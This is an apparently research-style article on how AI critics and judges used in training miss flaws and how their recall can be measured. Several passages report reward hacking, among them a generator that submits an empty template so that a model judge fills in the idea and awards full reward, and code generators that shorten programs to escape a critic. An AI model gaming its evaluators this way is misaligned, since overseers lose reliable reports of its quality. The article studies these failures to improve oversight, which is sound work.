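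The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they did not test it by changing the weights. The pattern still fits the worked example, with false claims in the role of D, because the reward hardly covers them and longer answers that contain them score better on everything else.

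Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 of the judges' mistakes into categories and found that the proportions barely changed during training, even as the number of mistakes grew. This finding fits the example less well, because the example predicts that training will concentrate on the flaws that the evaluator misses most. The proportions could stay stable if the judges were about equally weak on every category, or if the generator concentrated on particular tricks within each one. The categories describe how judges misread a rubric, so they don't cover flaws that the rubric omits. The references were all other models, and each configuration had only one training run.

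### Outputs with less to criticise

A rubric that rewards answers for including more points encourages longer answers, but a critic that only looks for faults can encourage shorter ones, because an output that attempts less gives it less to criticise. For example, a vague research plan contains few claims that anyone could refute, and a program that handles only the simplest inputs has fewer lines that could contain a bug.

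*RLAC* (2025), which introduces a method for training a critic alongside the generator, reports that a code generator facing an unchanging critic avoided detection by simplifying or shortening its programs instead of fixing the bugs. Image generators can behave similarly. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) rewarded a model for following instructions about which objects to show and how to arrange them. The model produced the right objects but often left the background simplified or missing.

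Omissions are hard for a critic to catch. It can point to a faulty line of code, but it can object to a missing feature only if it knows what the task required. A rater can reduce the problem by scoring how much an output achieves as well as how many flaws it has. That gives longer outputs an advantage again, so the developer has to balance the two scores.

### Exploiting the judge

Some exploits have little to do with the quality of the output. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Each research question came from a published paper, and a language-model judge compared the model's proposal with the paper's abstract. The reward was 1 if the two ideas matched and 0 if they didn't.

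The generator learned to submit an empty template, with text such as "... your answer here ..." where the idea should have been. The judge could see the question and the abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself while reasoning. It then compared that idea with the abstract, found a close match and gave a reward of 1. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), rose sharply, and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. The researchers discovered the exploit by reading outputs that had received the full reward, and they fixed it by changing the judge.

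They had also seen milder problems, including ideas that were too long, too vague, or specific but irrelevant. They tried over fifty ways of prompting the judge and eventually replaced it with several models that discuss each idea. On 177 examples labelled by experts, the share of rewards that were deserved rose from 85% to 100%. But those examples came from earlier training runs, so by the logic of the worked example, this result can't rule out a new exploit that appears only when a generator trains against the new judge.

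This exploit needs a judge that can see the answer and tends to complete unfinished text. A human rater would spot an empty template immediately. The broader risk for human raters is that a critic or judge charitably fills a gap, for example by describing an argument as if the output had made it. The rater can then credit the output with work it doesn't contain.

### Blind spots in common

Developers often build the critic and the generator from the same or similar models, and Saunders and colleagues used a single model for both. If the generator has a fact wrong, a critic built this way probably has it wrong too.

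Suppose 20% of a generator's outputs are flawed and a critic misses 30% of the flaws in a standard test. If the critic's misses are unrelated to the generator's mistakes, 6% of outputs will contain a flaw the critic misses. If the two share so many misconceptions that the critic misses 80% of this generator's flaws, the figure is 16%. The standard test would reveal the difference only if it used this generator's outputs.

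*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces a measure of how much two language models' mistakes overlap, adjusted for chance agreement. Model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. More capable models also made more similar mistakes, which suggests that improving both the critic and the generator won't necessarily make their errors more independent. The study measures similarity between existing models, so it doesn't show that training against a similar critic makes the problem worse. The selection mechanism gives a reason to expect that it would, because the critic rarely reports misconceptions it shares with the generator from the start.

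The mistakes made by two of the judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used give some support to this concern. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Using one to check the other would probably catch fewer mistakes than their separate error rates suggest.

Saunders and colleagues found a more hopeful trend. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, even when people had found flaws in them, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. The researchers did not know whether this trend would continue if reinforcement learning trained both the summariser and the critic, and that training would push the summariser towards flaws that both models miss.

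### Written critics and scalar ones

The word "critic" refers to very different systems in this literature. In reinforcement learning, it traditionally means a network that predicts future reward as a single number. Han et al. and Liang et al. use it in that sense. The table shows what determined the reward in each experiment.

| Study | What set the reward | Did it write anything about the output? |
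|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A reward model | No |
| Wen and colleagues | A reward model | No |
| Han and colleagues | A network that predicts success | No |
| Liang and colleagues | Automatic scores for images | No |
| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | A language model's answers to questions | Only those answers |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A language model applying a rubric | An explanation for each mark, but only the marks counted |
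| Salimi and colleagues | A language model comparing ideas | Reasoning, but only the verdict counted |
| *RLAC* | A critic that looks for failures | Yes, as test cases for code |

No person read a critic's report before rating the output in any of these experiments. A person can reject a false criticism, notice an obvious omission and ask what a vague sentence means, so some exploits that work on a model judge would fail on a person. But people can also be hurried or persuaded, as Wen and colleagues show.

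The results on scalar rewards still matter for a system with a written critic. A critic can improve people's ratings, but in ordinary RLHF the generator trains against a reward model's score. It can therefore exploit flaws that both the rater and the critic missed, as well as errors the reward model makes when it generalises from those ratings.

The closest evidence on written criticism is the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which training with a critic prevented accuracy from falling late in training. But the critic was also learning, so the experiment doesn't show how long a frozen critic would have stayed effective.

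### Stopping before the harm

A developer might reply that training can stop before any of this does damage. In the worked example, even with D earning 1.3, the share of flawed outputs falls from 40% to 26% at a strength of about 2, and it doesn't rise back above 40% until the strength reaches about 5.9. The experiments also support this reply. The generator improved before it got worse in both the rubric study by Yang and colleagues and the frozen-critic experiment. The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a strong judge was still improving on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, when training ended.

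It is hard to know when to stop training, because the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked. Yang and colleagues could see the peak only because they used a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require one. They have the generator write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers falls when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the generator learns the rubric's requirements. It reached its smallest value within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But the panel was scoring answers against the same rubric, so a developer can use this signal to detect when the generator has begun to exploit the judge's mistakes, but not when it has begun to exploit omissions in the rubric.

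A stronger penalty for drifting from the original generator doesn't avoid the problem either. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the growth of the reward, but models with and without it showed similar exploits once they reached similar rewards. The same is true of the formula in the worked example, where a heavier penalty weakens the training but each level of average reward still corresponds to one mix of outputs. Combining several different rewards did more to reduce and delay the exploits, though Liang and colleagues still recommend stopping training early as a safeguard.

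Stopping training early also fails when the exploit is the first behavior that earns much reward. Salimi and colleagues' generator earned almost no reward until it started producing the empty template, so there was no earlier period of real improvement to return to.

Even a well-chosen stopping point minimises only the total number of flaws. In the worked example, type D flaws have doubled from 10% to 20% of outputs by the time the total is near its lowest. If types A to C are awkward phrasing and D is a security hole, the generator becomes more dangerous from the start of training, even while the number of flawed outputs is falling.

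## What happens when a critic learns from incomplete lists of flaws?

The critic in the previous section's worked example caught three types of flaw and nearly always missed a fourth. Such a gap can come from the lists of flaws that developers use to train critics. Annotators may have missed the flaw, so no list contains it. Training may penalize the critic for reporting the flaw because it isn't on the list. Or the lists may contain the flaw, but training still teaches the critic to leave it out. In all three cases the critic fails to report a real flaw, but the remedies differ.

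### Flaws that no annotator noticed

When Saunders and colleagues collected criticisms of summaries, they treated a summary as flawless if the contractor wrote no criticism of it. If a contractor overlooked a summary's only flaw, the model therefore learned from that example that the summary was flawless.

Contractors working alone found the intended flaw in only 27% of the misleading summaries described earlier. People probably notice ordinary flaws more often, but raters need the most help with flaws that are hard to spot. A critic that perfectly reproduced human lists would mostly report what a careful person could have found alone.

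A critic can sometimes generalise to flaws missing from its lists, even though nothing in the training data encourages it to report them. CriticGPT learned mainly from bugs planted in code, yet it also found problems in non-code answers that a rater had called flawless.

Critic models often miss flaws in practice. In *CriticEval* (2024), a test of language models as critics, human annotators sorted the failures in model-written criticism by type and found that missed errors were the most frequent failure in feedback on a single answer. We can't tell from this count whether incomplete training data was the cause.

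### True criticisms marked as false

Suppose a program has five real flaws and its reference list contains three of them. A critic that names all five makes no mistakes, but its measured precision is only 60%. A critic that names only the three listed flaws scores 100%. Both have perfect recall against the list, so the less informative critic gets the better overall score.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, ran into this problem when they asked models for synonyms and scored the answers against WordNet, a database of English words. The smallest model (3 billion parameters) named 23% of the listed synonyms and the largest (72 billion) named 58%, but the largest model's measured precision was slightly lower, at 13% compared with 15%. WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, which a larger model may be better at thinking of, so Chen and colleagues treat the precision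 figures as lower bounds.

Measured recall can also be misleading. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that a written specification sometimes leaves open what a program should return. If the test suite accepts only one answer in such a case, measured recall depends on the suite as much as on the auditor.

The damage is greater when the list also determines the critic's reward. Suppose the critic gains 1 for each criticism on the list and loses 1 for any other. If annotators notice a real flaw with probability $a$, reporting it earns on average

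$$a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

The critic earns 0.6 for reporting a flaw that 80% of annotators notice, and −0.46 for reporting one that 27% notice. Training would teach it to omit the less noticed flaw even if it could prove the flaw was there.

A smaller penalty encourages the critic to report flaws that fewer annotators notice, but it also encourages guessing. If the penalty for an unlisted criticism is $k$ instead of 1, reporting a flaw raises the expected reward whenever $a$ is above $k/(1+k)$. With $k = 0.2$ the threshold is about 17%, so the flaw that 27% of annotators notice is worth reporting. But any guess with a better than 17% chance of matching the list is also worth reporting, so the critic will produce many more false claims.

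### Flaws that training drops

A critic can also stop reporting flaws that are on its lists. Researchers have studied a similar problem in generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. The data usually fall into clusters called modes. In a collection of animal photographs, cats might be one mode and horses another. Mode coverage is how well the model's output spreads across the modes.

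The problem is well known in generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network makes images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes how the image-making network often learns to make only a few of the kinds of image in the training data, and in the worst case produces a single image over and over. *Generative Adversarial Parallelization* (2016) explains why this can happen. If cat pictures fool the discriminator, training doesn't push the network to make horse pictures until the discriminator gets better at spotting fake cats.

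For a critic, the modes would be types of flaw, such as security holes, missing cases and wrong units. A critic with poor coverage might report security holes reliably and wrong units almost never, even though annotators listed both.

A flaw that no annotator noticed lies outside the support of the data, which is the set of criticisms that appear in the lists. Even a critic that matched the lists exactly would never report it, so a better training method can't be relied on to fix the problem.

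### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes it possible to say which training methods tend to drop modes. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the answer depends on which of them comes first. Let $p(c)$ be the share of criticism $c$ in the lists for an output, and $q(c)$ the probability that the critic writes it. The forward and reverse divergences are

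$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)} \qquad\quad D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q(c)\ln\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

The forward divergence averages over the criticisms on the lists, so it is large when the critic rarely makes a criticism that annotators often made. The reverse divergence averages over the critic's own criticisms, so it is large when the critic makes criticisms that rarely appear on the lists.

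Suppose the lists contain criticisms A, B and C in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A fourth criticism, D, is true but unlisted.

| Critic | A | B | C | D | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the lists | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 0.69 |
| Nearly always gives A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Sometimes gives D | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite |

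For the critic that always gives A, the forward divergence is infinite because B and C appear on the lists but have zero probability under $q$. The reverse divergence has one nonzero term, $1 \times \ln(1/0.5) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. Minimising the reverse divergence can therefore produce a critic that ignores half of what annotators wrote.

By contrast, the critic that sometimes gives D has a small forward divergence but an infinite reverse divergence, because D never appears on the lists. Minimising the reverse divergence from the lists would therefore let a critic omit listed flaws but rule out true criticisms that annotators had missed.

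The gap can be serious even when the divergence is finite. If each critic wrote eight independent criticisms, the critic that matches the lists would include C at least once 83% of the time, compared with only 8% for the critic that nearly always gives A.

### Imitation and reward

Imitation corresponds to the forward direction. A critic trained to predict what annotators wrote learns to maximise the average log-probability of the listed criticisms, which is equivalent to minimising $D(p\,\|\,q)$. The penalty for giving a listed criticism almost no probability is very large, so imitation encourages the critic to cover the whole list.

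Reinforcement learning scores only what the critic writes. If the reward is for producing one good criticism, a critic that always gives A loses no reward by never mentioning B or C. If raters find A slightly more convincing, concentrating on A is the best strategy.

The previous section's formula for training with a penalty on drift also applies to critics. In effect, such training minimises the reverse divergence from the distribution that the formula gives. Suppose that A, B and C are all true but earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 because some are easier to appreciate than others. If the critic starts from the proportions on the lists, C falls from 20% of its criticisms to 4% at a strength of 4 and to about 0.01% at a strength of 16. The critic then almost never reports C, even though C is a real flaw that was on its lists and earned a positive reward.

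A critic trained by imitation won't necessarily produce varied criticisms of a particular output. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic this way and published randomly chosen samples. In one, the critic made several attempts at criticizing a summary about human rights, and five distinct criticisms remained after the researchers removed duplicates. All five concerned the word "principals", so a rater who read them all would have learned of only one flaw. Three correctly said that the word should be "principles", and two suggested adding a letter. This isn't proof of a dropped mode, because almost any model would produce near-copies when sampled with little randomness.

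### Did reinforcement learning narrow CriticGPT?

Mode dropping might explain why CriticGPT's recall could fall below ChatGPT's after reinforcement learning alone. Training may have focused the critic on types of bug that reliably earned high rankings. McAleese and colleagues don't make this claim, and instead point to the critic's caution and shorter training.

Another of their experiments counts against the mode-dropping interpretation. They trained a version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training duration closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on naturally occurring bugs, even without the beam search. Differences in the amount of training therefore probably explain much of the original shortfall.

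Recall can also fall without any loss of coverage. A critic that withheld the least certain third of its comments on every type of bug would miss more bugs but still report every type. Contractors also ranked whole reports and marked them down for missing severe problems, so the reward was not for a single good criticism.

CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This is the stronger sign of a coverage problem, and it suggests that the omissions come more from the contents of the training data than from the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. Comparing recall on each type of flaw before and after reinforcement learning would help separate the two explanations.

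### Where the analogy fails

The analogy with generative models is reasoning, not an experimental result. It explains why a critic that imitates incomplete lists of flaws tends to miss the flaws they omit, and why rewarding a critic for good criticisms can lead it to leave out some true ones. But critics differ from image models in two important ways.

The first is that a critic's omissions change the outputs it will later review, because a generator trained against the critic moves towards whatever the critic doesn't report. An image model's omissions don't change its data in this way. If it never produces an animal that makes up 1% of the data, the animal still makes up 1% afterwards. Suppose that 60% of the generator's outputs are sound, 39% have flaws that the critic catches 90% of the time, and 1% have a flaw that it never catches. The results below use the rewards and the training strength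 of 4 from the previous section's first example.

| Type of output | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 60% | 96.7% |
| Flaws the critic usually catches | 39% | 1.7% |
| Flaw the critic never catches | 1% | 1.6% |

The flaw the critic misses accounts for 2.5% of flawed outputs before training and 48% afterwards. A test before training would show that missing it lowers the critic's recall by only 2.5 points, which a developer might reasonably accept.

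Average measures are therefore a poor guide to which omissions matter. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) proposes a method that aims to guarantee that every mode is covered, and accepts a fairly small overall distance between the model and the data instead of driving it towards zero. This goal suits critics better, and would mean accepting somewhat lower average recall in exchange for some chance of catching each type of flaw.

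The other difference works in the critic's favour. Each criticism is a claim that someone can check on its own, whereas one picture of a cat doesn't show whether a model has stopped producing pictures of horses. If a critic reports a flaw that isn't on the list and a validator (a person, tool or model) confirms it, the developer can add the flaw to the list and reward similar criticisms. The developer doesn't need to know how common the flaw is or what else is missing from the list.

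### Why review removes errors but not omissions

Checking criticisms one by one improves a list in only one direction, as Chen and colleagues argue. They study language models that write answer keys, so applying their results to lists of flaws is an inference. But the argument carries over directly. Let $L$ be a list and $F$ the set of real flaws. A reviewer goes through $L$ and strikes out a set of false entries, $E$. The list's precision rises, but its recall becomes

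$$\frac{|(L \setminus E) \cap F|}{|F|} = \frac{|L \cap F|}{|F|}$$

which is what it was before. Even a reviewer who judges every entry perfectly gets the same result, because a missing flaw gives the reviewer nothing to judge. Any number of further rounds leaves the omissions in place.

The formula is true almost by definition, but in practice reviewers who are allowed to add entries may not find the missing ones. To test whether they do, Chen and colleagues took 240 lists of synonyms and either added two wrong words or removed two right ones. They then asked models to repair the lists, and gave them intact lists for comparison.

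| Reviewer | Wrong words removed | Missing words restored | Words added to each intact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The two smaller models were about six or seven times as likely to remove a wrong word as to restore a missing one. The largest model restored more missing words, but it also added many more words to lists that supposedly needed none. Some of those additions may have been synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the errors.

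The researchers therefore repeated the test with a task that has a complete answer. GPT-5.1 saw 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list of the words that supposedly satisfied it. It caught 94% of the wrong entries and restored 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of intact lists and added words to 54% of them. Chen and colleagues subtracted these rates to estimate its advantage over indiscriminate editing. The advantage was 30 points for wrong entries and 9 points for missing ones, and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

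People who edited CriticGPT's reports likewise removed false claims without making the reports more comprehensive. The validator in DeepSeekMath-V2 has the same limit. Comparing the verifier's score with the experts' score usually catches a fatal error that the verifier overlooked, but only if the experts noticed it.

### Judging one item and listing them all

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between judging and listing. On the task with 15 words, models either judged each word separately or listed every word that satisfied the rule. They scored both with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect answer. Listing stayed behind judging as the Qwen2.5 models got larger. From the smallest model to the largest, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

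The models clearly understood the rules. When the three smaller ones wrote the rule as a short program, the program's F1 was at least 0.98. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering also cut its gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01, presumably because it could check the words one at a time.

A critic rarely has such a rule. For example, no short program picks out everything wrong with a research plan. A critic's task is more like writing tests for a program from a description of what it should do, though the mistakes in that task were mostly wrong expected results rather than forgotten tests. Reasoning reduced the gap on that task from 0.27 to 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8 but didn't help GPT-5.1. Critics that reason at length should therefore miss fewer flaws than critics that answer immediately, but there is little reason to expect their lists to be complete.

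Chen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained on an incomplete key. They rewarded one copy of a small model according to a key that another model had written, and a second copy according to the reference answers. On arithmetic questions, the key contained 93% of the right answers, and the copy trained on it was 1.9 points less accurate than the second copy. On synonyms, the key contained 51%, and the gap was 18.5 points. The synonym figure is less reliable because the researchers marked both copies against WordNet, which had also supplied the second copy's rewards. The keys also contained some wrong answers, so omissions don't account for the whole gap.

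The field evidence is suggestive but weak. In a school-assessment system with 43,227 scored items, an automated grader attributed 316 failures to answers missing from an answer key and 33 to wrong answers included in a key. As the keys went through rounds of review, wrong answers fell and omissions rose. But when the grader marked failed items of this kind again, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time.

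### More annotators

The simplest way to get fuller lists is to ask several people to review each output and combine what they find. If each reviewer independently has a 27% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 47% with two reviewers, 61% with three and 79% with five.

Real annotators often miss the same things. Suppose each annotator has a 54% chance of finding each flaw in one half of the set and no chance of finding any in the other half. One annotator still finds 27% of all the flaws on average, but five together find only 49%, and no number of them can find more than half. Adding one person with different expertise would then help more than adding five more with similar backgrounds.

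Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, applied this idea to models. Four language models criticised each answer, and each criticism had to give the flaw's location, description, type and severity, and suggest a revision. GPT-4 then sorted the criticisms into seven quality categories, merged the accurate ones and corrected or discarded the rest. This order makes sense given the argument about review, because pooling adds flaws to the list before the filter removes false claims.

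A 7-billion-parameter critic trained on the results scored 75.7% on CriticBench, a test of critics, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4. That is a good result for a small model, but it doesn't measure how many flaws all four models had missed.

Two of Lan and colleagues' design choices are also useful for human annotators. They had the four models write their criticisms separately, because early tests suggested that seeing another model's criticisms could make a critic's less varied and less comprehensive. They also withheld reference answers on math and coding questions, where showing one tended to make the criticisms less diverse.

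### Asking what else is wrong

An annotator who sees the flaws already found can spend all their time looking for others. Saunders and colleagues used a version of this method. They showed contractors between 8 and 16 model-written criticisms of a summary and asked whether the contractors had a substantially different and better one. If none of the model's criticisms was helpful, they asked whether any helpful criticism existed. Because the first question was about better criticisms, a contractor who spotted a new but lesser flaw had no reason to report it.

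The existing list may also narrow annotators' search, as the early tests by Lan and colleagues suggest. Annotators could avoid this by writing their own criticisms first and reading the combined list afterwards. That takes more work, because several people will describe the same obvious flaws before anyone looks for the others.

Telling a model to be complete may not work. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, tested models on explanations of Formula 1 racing decisions, for which timing data provide a full list of relevant facts. When the prompt told five models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five improved. Small models trained on explanations that included the key facts reached a recall of about 0.97. Those explanations followed fixed templates, so the models may have learned the template more than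 they learned to be thorough. Still, the result suggests that complete examples help more than instructions to be complete.

A developer can also screen out poor lists. Chen and colleagues discarded any model-written test suite that rejected a program known to be correct. On one set of programming problems, the suites wrongly rejected between 58% and 95% of correct programs before this check, and the remaining suites rejected at most about 5% after it. But most suites failed the check. A developer could similarly plant a flaw in each output and discard critics' lists that don't mention it. This would remove careless work, but a list that includes the planted flaw could still omit less obvious ones.

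### Rewarding new true criticisms

A developer can reward the critic for finding flaws that annotators missed. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. No human label will identify programs that contain it, so a model trained to predict those labels won't learn to recognise it. But a person might be able to verify the vulnerability once a critic described it, and a model that predicts what people can verify could reward the critic for describing it. Saunders and colleagues call this discussion highly speculative and did not test the idea.

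The reward needs a careful definition of "new". If every valid comment earned a reward, the critic could collect five rewards by describing the misuse of "principals" five times. Comments about the same flaw should therefore count once, however the critic words them. The reward should also depend on severity, because almost any long output has many real but trivial flaws.

Reinforcement learning also works only if the critic already makes the new criticism at least occasionally. If the critic mentions a flaw once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples eight attempts per output, the critic will mention the flaw at least once for about 0.8% of the outputs that have it. Training can make this rare criticism more common, but it can't reward a criticism the critic never makes, so it works best alongside more varied annotators.

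### Leaving unlisted criticisms unscored

Developers can avoid marking true criticisms as false by treating unlisted criticisms as unknown until someone checks them. Suppose a critic makes 1,000 criticisms, of which 600 match the lists. Scoring the rest as errors gives a precision of 60%. If a validator checks a random 50 of the other 400 and confirms 30, about 240 of the 400 are probably true, and the estimated precision is 84%, with a standard error of just under 3 points.

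Ignoring unlisted criticisms during training would bring back the incentive to guess described earlier. A fairer method is to have the validator check a random tenth of them and to give each verdict ten times its usual weight. On average, the critic receives the same reward as if the validator had checked them all, although individual rewards become much noisier.

The method also depends on the validator's ability to confirm unfamiliar flaws. If a validator rejects a true criticism because it is obscure, the critic learns to leave that flaw out, just as it would from an incomplete list.

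## How can one measure what a critic misses?

A validator can measure a critic's precision by checking its criticisms one at a time. Recall is harder to measure because its denominator includes flaws that nobody has found. Suppose a critic reports nine of the ten flaws on a reference list. If the list is complete, the critic's recall is 90%. If the output has 30 more flaws that neither the annotators nor the critic found, its actual recall is 22.5%, but the measured recall is still 90%.

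Developers have to estimate recall, the share of flaws that a critic finds. They can plant flaws, ask experts to list naturally occurring ones, compare lists from independent reviewers, or run the critic many times to see what else it finds. Any of these methods can make a critic look more thorough than it is.

### Planted flaws

A developer can plant flaws in an output and calculate the share that a critic finds. It is harder to know whether the critic finds natural flaws as often. Suppose a critic finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 12 natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the 12 are about 80% of the natural flaws, so there are about 15 natural flaws and the critic missed about three.

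A critic's catch rate can be much higher on planted bugs than on natural ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* tested an AI auditor that reads a program and decides whether to block it. In eight readings of each program, the auditor blocked 90 of 92 programs with planted bugs but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. A developer who saw only those 33 blocks and assumed the planted-bug catch rate of 98% would have estimated that the auditor missed about one natural bug, when it missed 77. Planting may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets used different programming problems and the programs with natural bugs had already passed one set of tests.

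Planted bugs can also be harder than natural ones. In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues found them both harder and, on average, more severe. CriticGPT, which learned mostly from planted bugs, still did better relative to ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones. A test with planted flaws therefore overstates the ability of a critic trained on flaws planted in the same way. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant subtle flaws that look more like natural ones, but did not try it.

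A critic's average detection rate on planted flaws can hide types of flaw that it mostly misses. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that a language model found 11 of 27 planted defects (41%). It found five of the six errors in naming reporting frameworks, but only one of nine breaches of style conventions and one of five defects in generated code. Breaking the results down by type reveals these differences, but only for the types of flaw that someone thought to plant.

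Planting one flaw at a time also doesn't show whether a critic keeps looking after it finds something. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) had two models audit records of financial agents' actions. When a record contained two defects, the auditors reported exactly one of them in 62–100% of tasks, depending on the setting, and both in at most 33%. The study's original answer key listed only one of the two, so the study initially scored correct reports of the other as errors. An answer key can be incomplete even when the flaws are planted, because a single edit can introduce more than one defect.

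### A result that did not survive correction

Planted flaws take a lot of work to make, so researchers are tempted to reuse a few of them many times. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. In the study, each version of a code reviewer ran three times on each of eight source files with planted defects. A version that reviewed the code twice found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a version that reviewed it once. A standard test gave p = 0.017, which most journals would accept as significant.

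That test assumes 24 independent results, but repeated runs on one file mostly agreed. Across the four versions in the study, 21 of the 32 combinations of file and version found the defect either every time or never. Kwon therefore compared the versions file by file. The two-pass version did better on five files and tied on three. If the versions were equally good, each of the five differences would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance that all five would point the same way is

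$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

The result is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. A second result, from a comparison with an outside tool, went from p = 0.019 to p = 0.109.

The second pass may not have caused most of the difference. The two-pass version found 20 defects in its first pass and only two more in its second. Another version received identical instructions for its first pass and found 15, so runs of what looks like the same reviewer can differ by five.

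Kwon concludes that the experiment was too small to detect an effect, and does not claim that there was none. Kwon estimates that a good test would need 12 to 25 files, depending on the size of the effect, and that more runs on the same eight files would not help. The same caution applies to any developer who measures a critic on a few planted flaws before and after a change.

### Flaws that experts have recorded

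Expert annotations avoid some of the artificiality of planted flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of questions with long solutions, in fields that include medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Each flawed solution comes with a record of where it goes wrong, what is wrong with it, or both. The errors in the medical solutions are models' own mistakes. Other errors are less natural, because experts wrote the flawed solutions to one set of science questions and models wrote some other flawed solutions on request.

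Such records could leave out many errors, judging by how often experts missed the recorded ones. On the medical questions, one clinician working alone identified the recorded error in 34.4% of flawed solutions, while the best model identified it in 80.4%. One programming test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program but misdescribed its errors or reasoned badly. Human experts identified the recorded problem in 26.4% of these arguments, and the best model did so in 40.1%. Recchia and colleagues found that people and models often missed subtle errors when an argument's conclusion was correct.

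Some of these failures may be disagreements about which flaw to report. For mathematics and science questions, the test counts only the first error in a solution, and for medical questions it uses one annotator's description, so a critic that names a different real error gets no credit. A language model decides whether two descriptions match, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this model may favour certain styles of explanation.

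*VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a critic for generated videos on 149 clips in which annotators had recorded 304 flaws, such as objects that move in physically impossible ways. The critic, a system that plans its checks and takes measurements, accounted for 228 of the flaws, and a single prompt to the same underlying model accounted for 222. The comparison used one annotator's records as the standard and did not count false alarms, so it can't show whether either critic found real flaws that the annotator missed, or how many flaws it invented. The researchers also used these clips during development, so the critic might do worse on new ones.

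### Estimating the unseen from an overlap

Two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of what both leave out. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws in a program, another finds 10, and six flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all flaws, the 10 they found imply a total of 20. In general, with lists of length $n_1$ and $n_2$ and $m$ flaws in common, the estimate is

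$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

If one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 in common, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain unseen. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying this estimate to software inspections.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the program has ten more flaws that neither reviewer could recognise. Both lists and the estimate of 20 would stay the same, but the true total would be 30, with 14 unseen.

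The estimate can be too low even if every flaw can be found. Suppose a program has 10 easy flaws, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 30 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reviewer finds 12 flaws on average, and about 8.4 of these appear on both lists. The formula then gives 144/8.4, or about 17 flaws, when there are 40. The lists overlap mostly because both reviewers find the easy flaws, and this overlap makes the search look nearly finished.

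Using a second language model as the other reviewer carries this risk, since models tend to make similar mistakes. A human expert with a different background would be better. But if two reviewers divide the work, so that one looks for security holes and the other for wrong units, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high.

Small lists also make the estimate unstable. If the two reviewers had shared five flaws instead of six, the estimated total would have been 24, with seven unseen. If they had shared seven, it would have been about 17, with two unseen. A validator should first remove spurious criticisms and decide carefully when two descriptions refer to the same flaw, because mistakes in either step change the estimate.

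### Sampling the critic many times

Language models can write a different report each time, so a critic that misses a flaw once may find it on another attempt. If it makes a criticism with probability $p$ per sample, the chance that the criticism appears at least once in $n$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Probability per sample | At least once in 8 samples | At least once in 100 samples |
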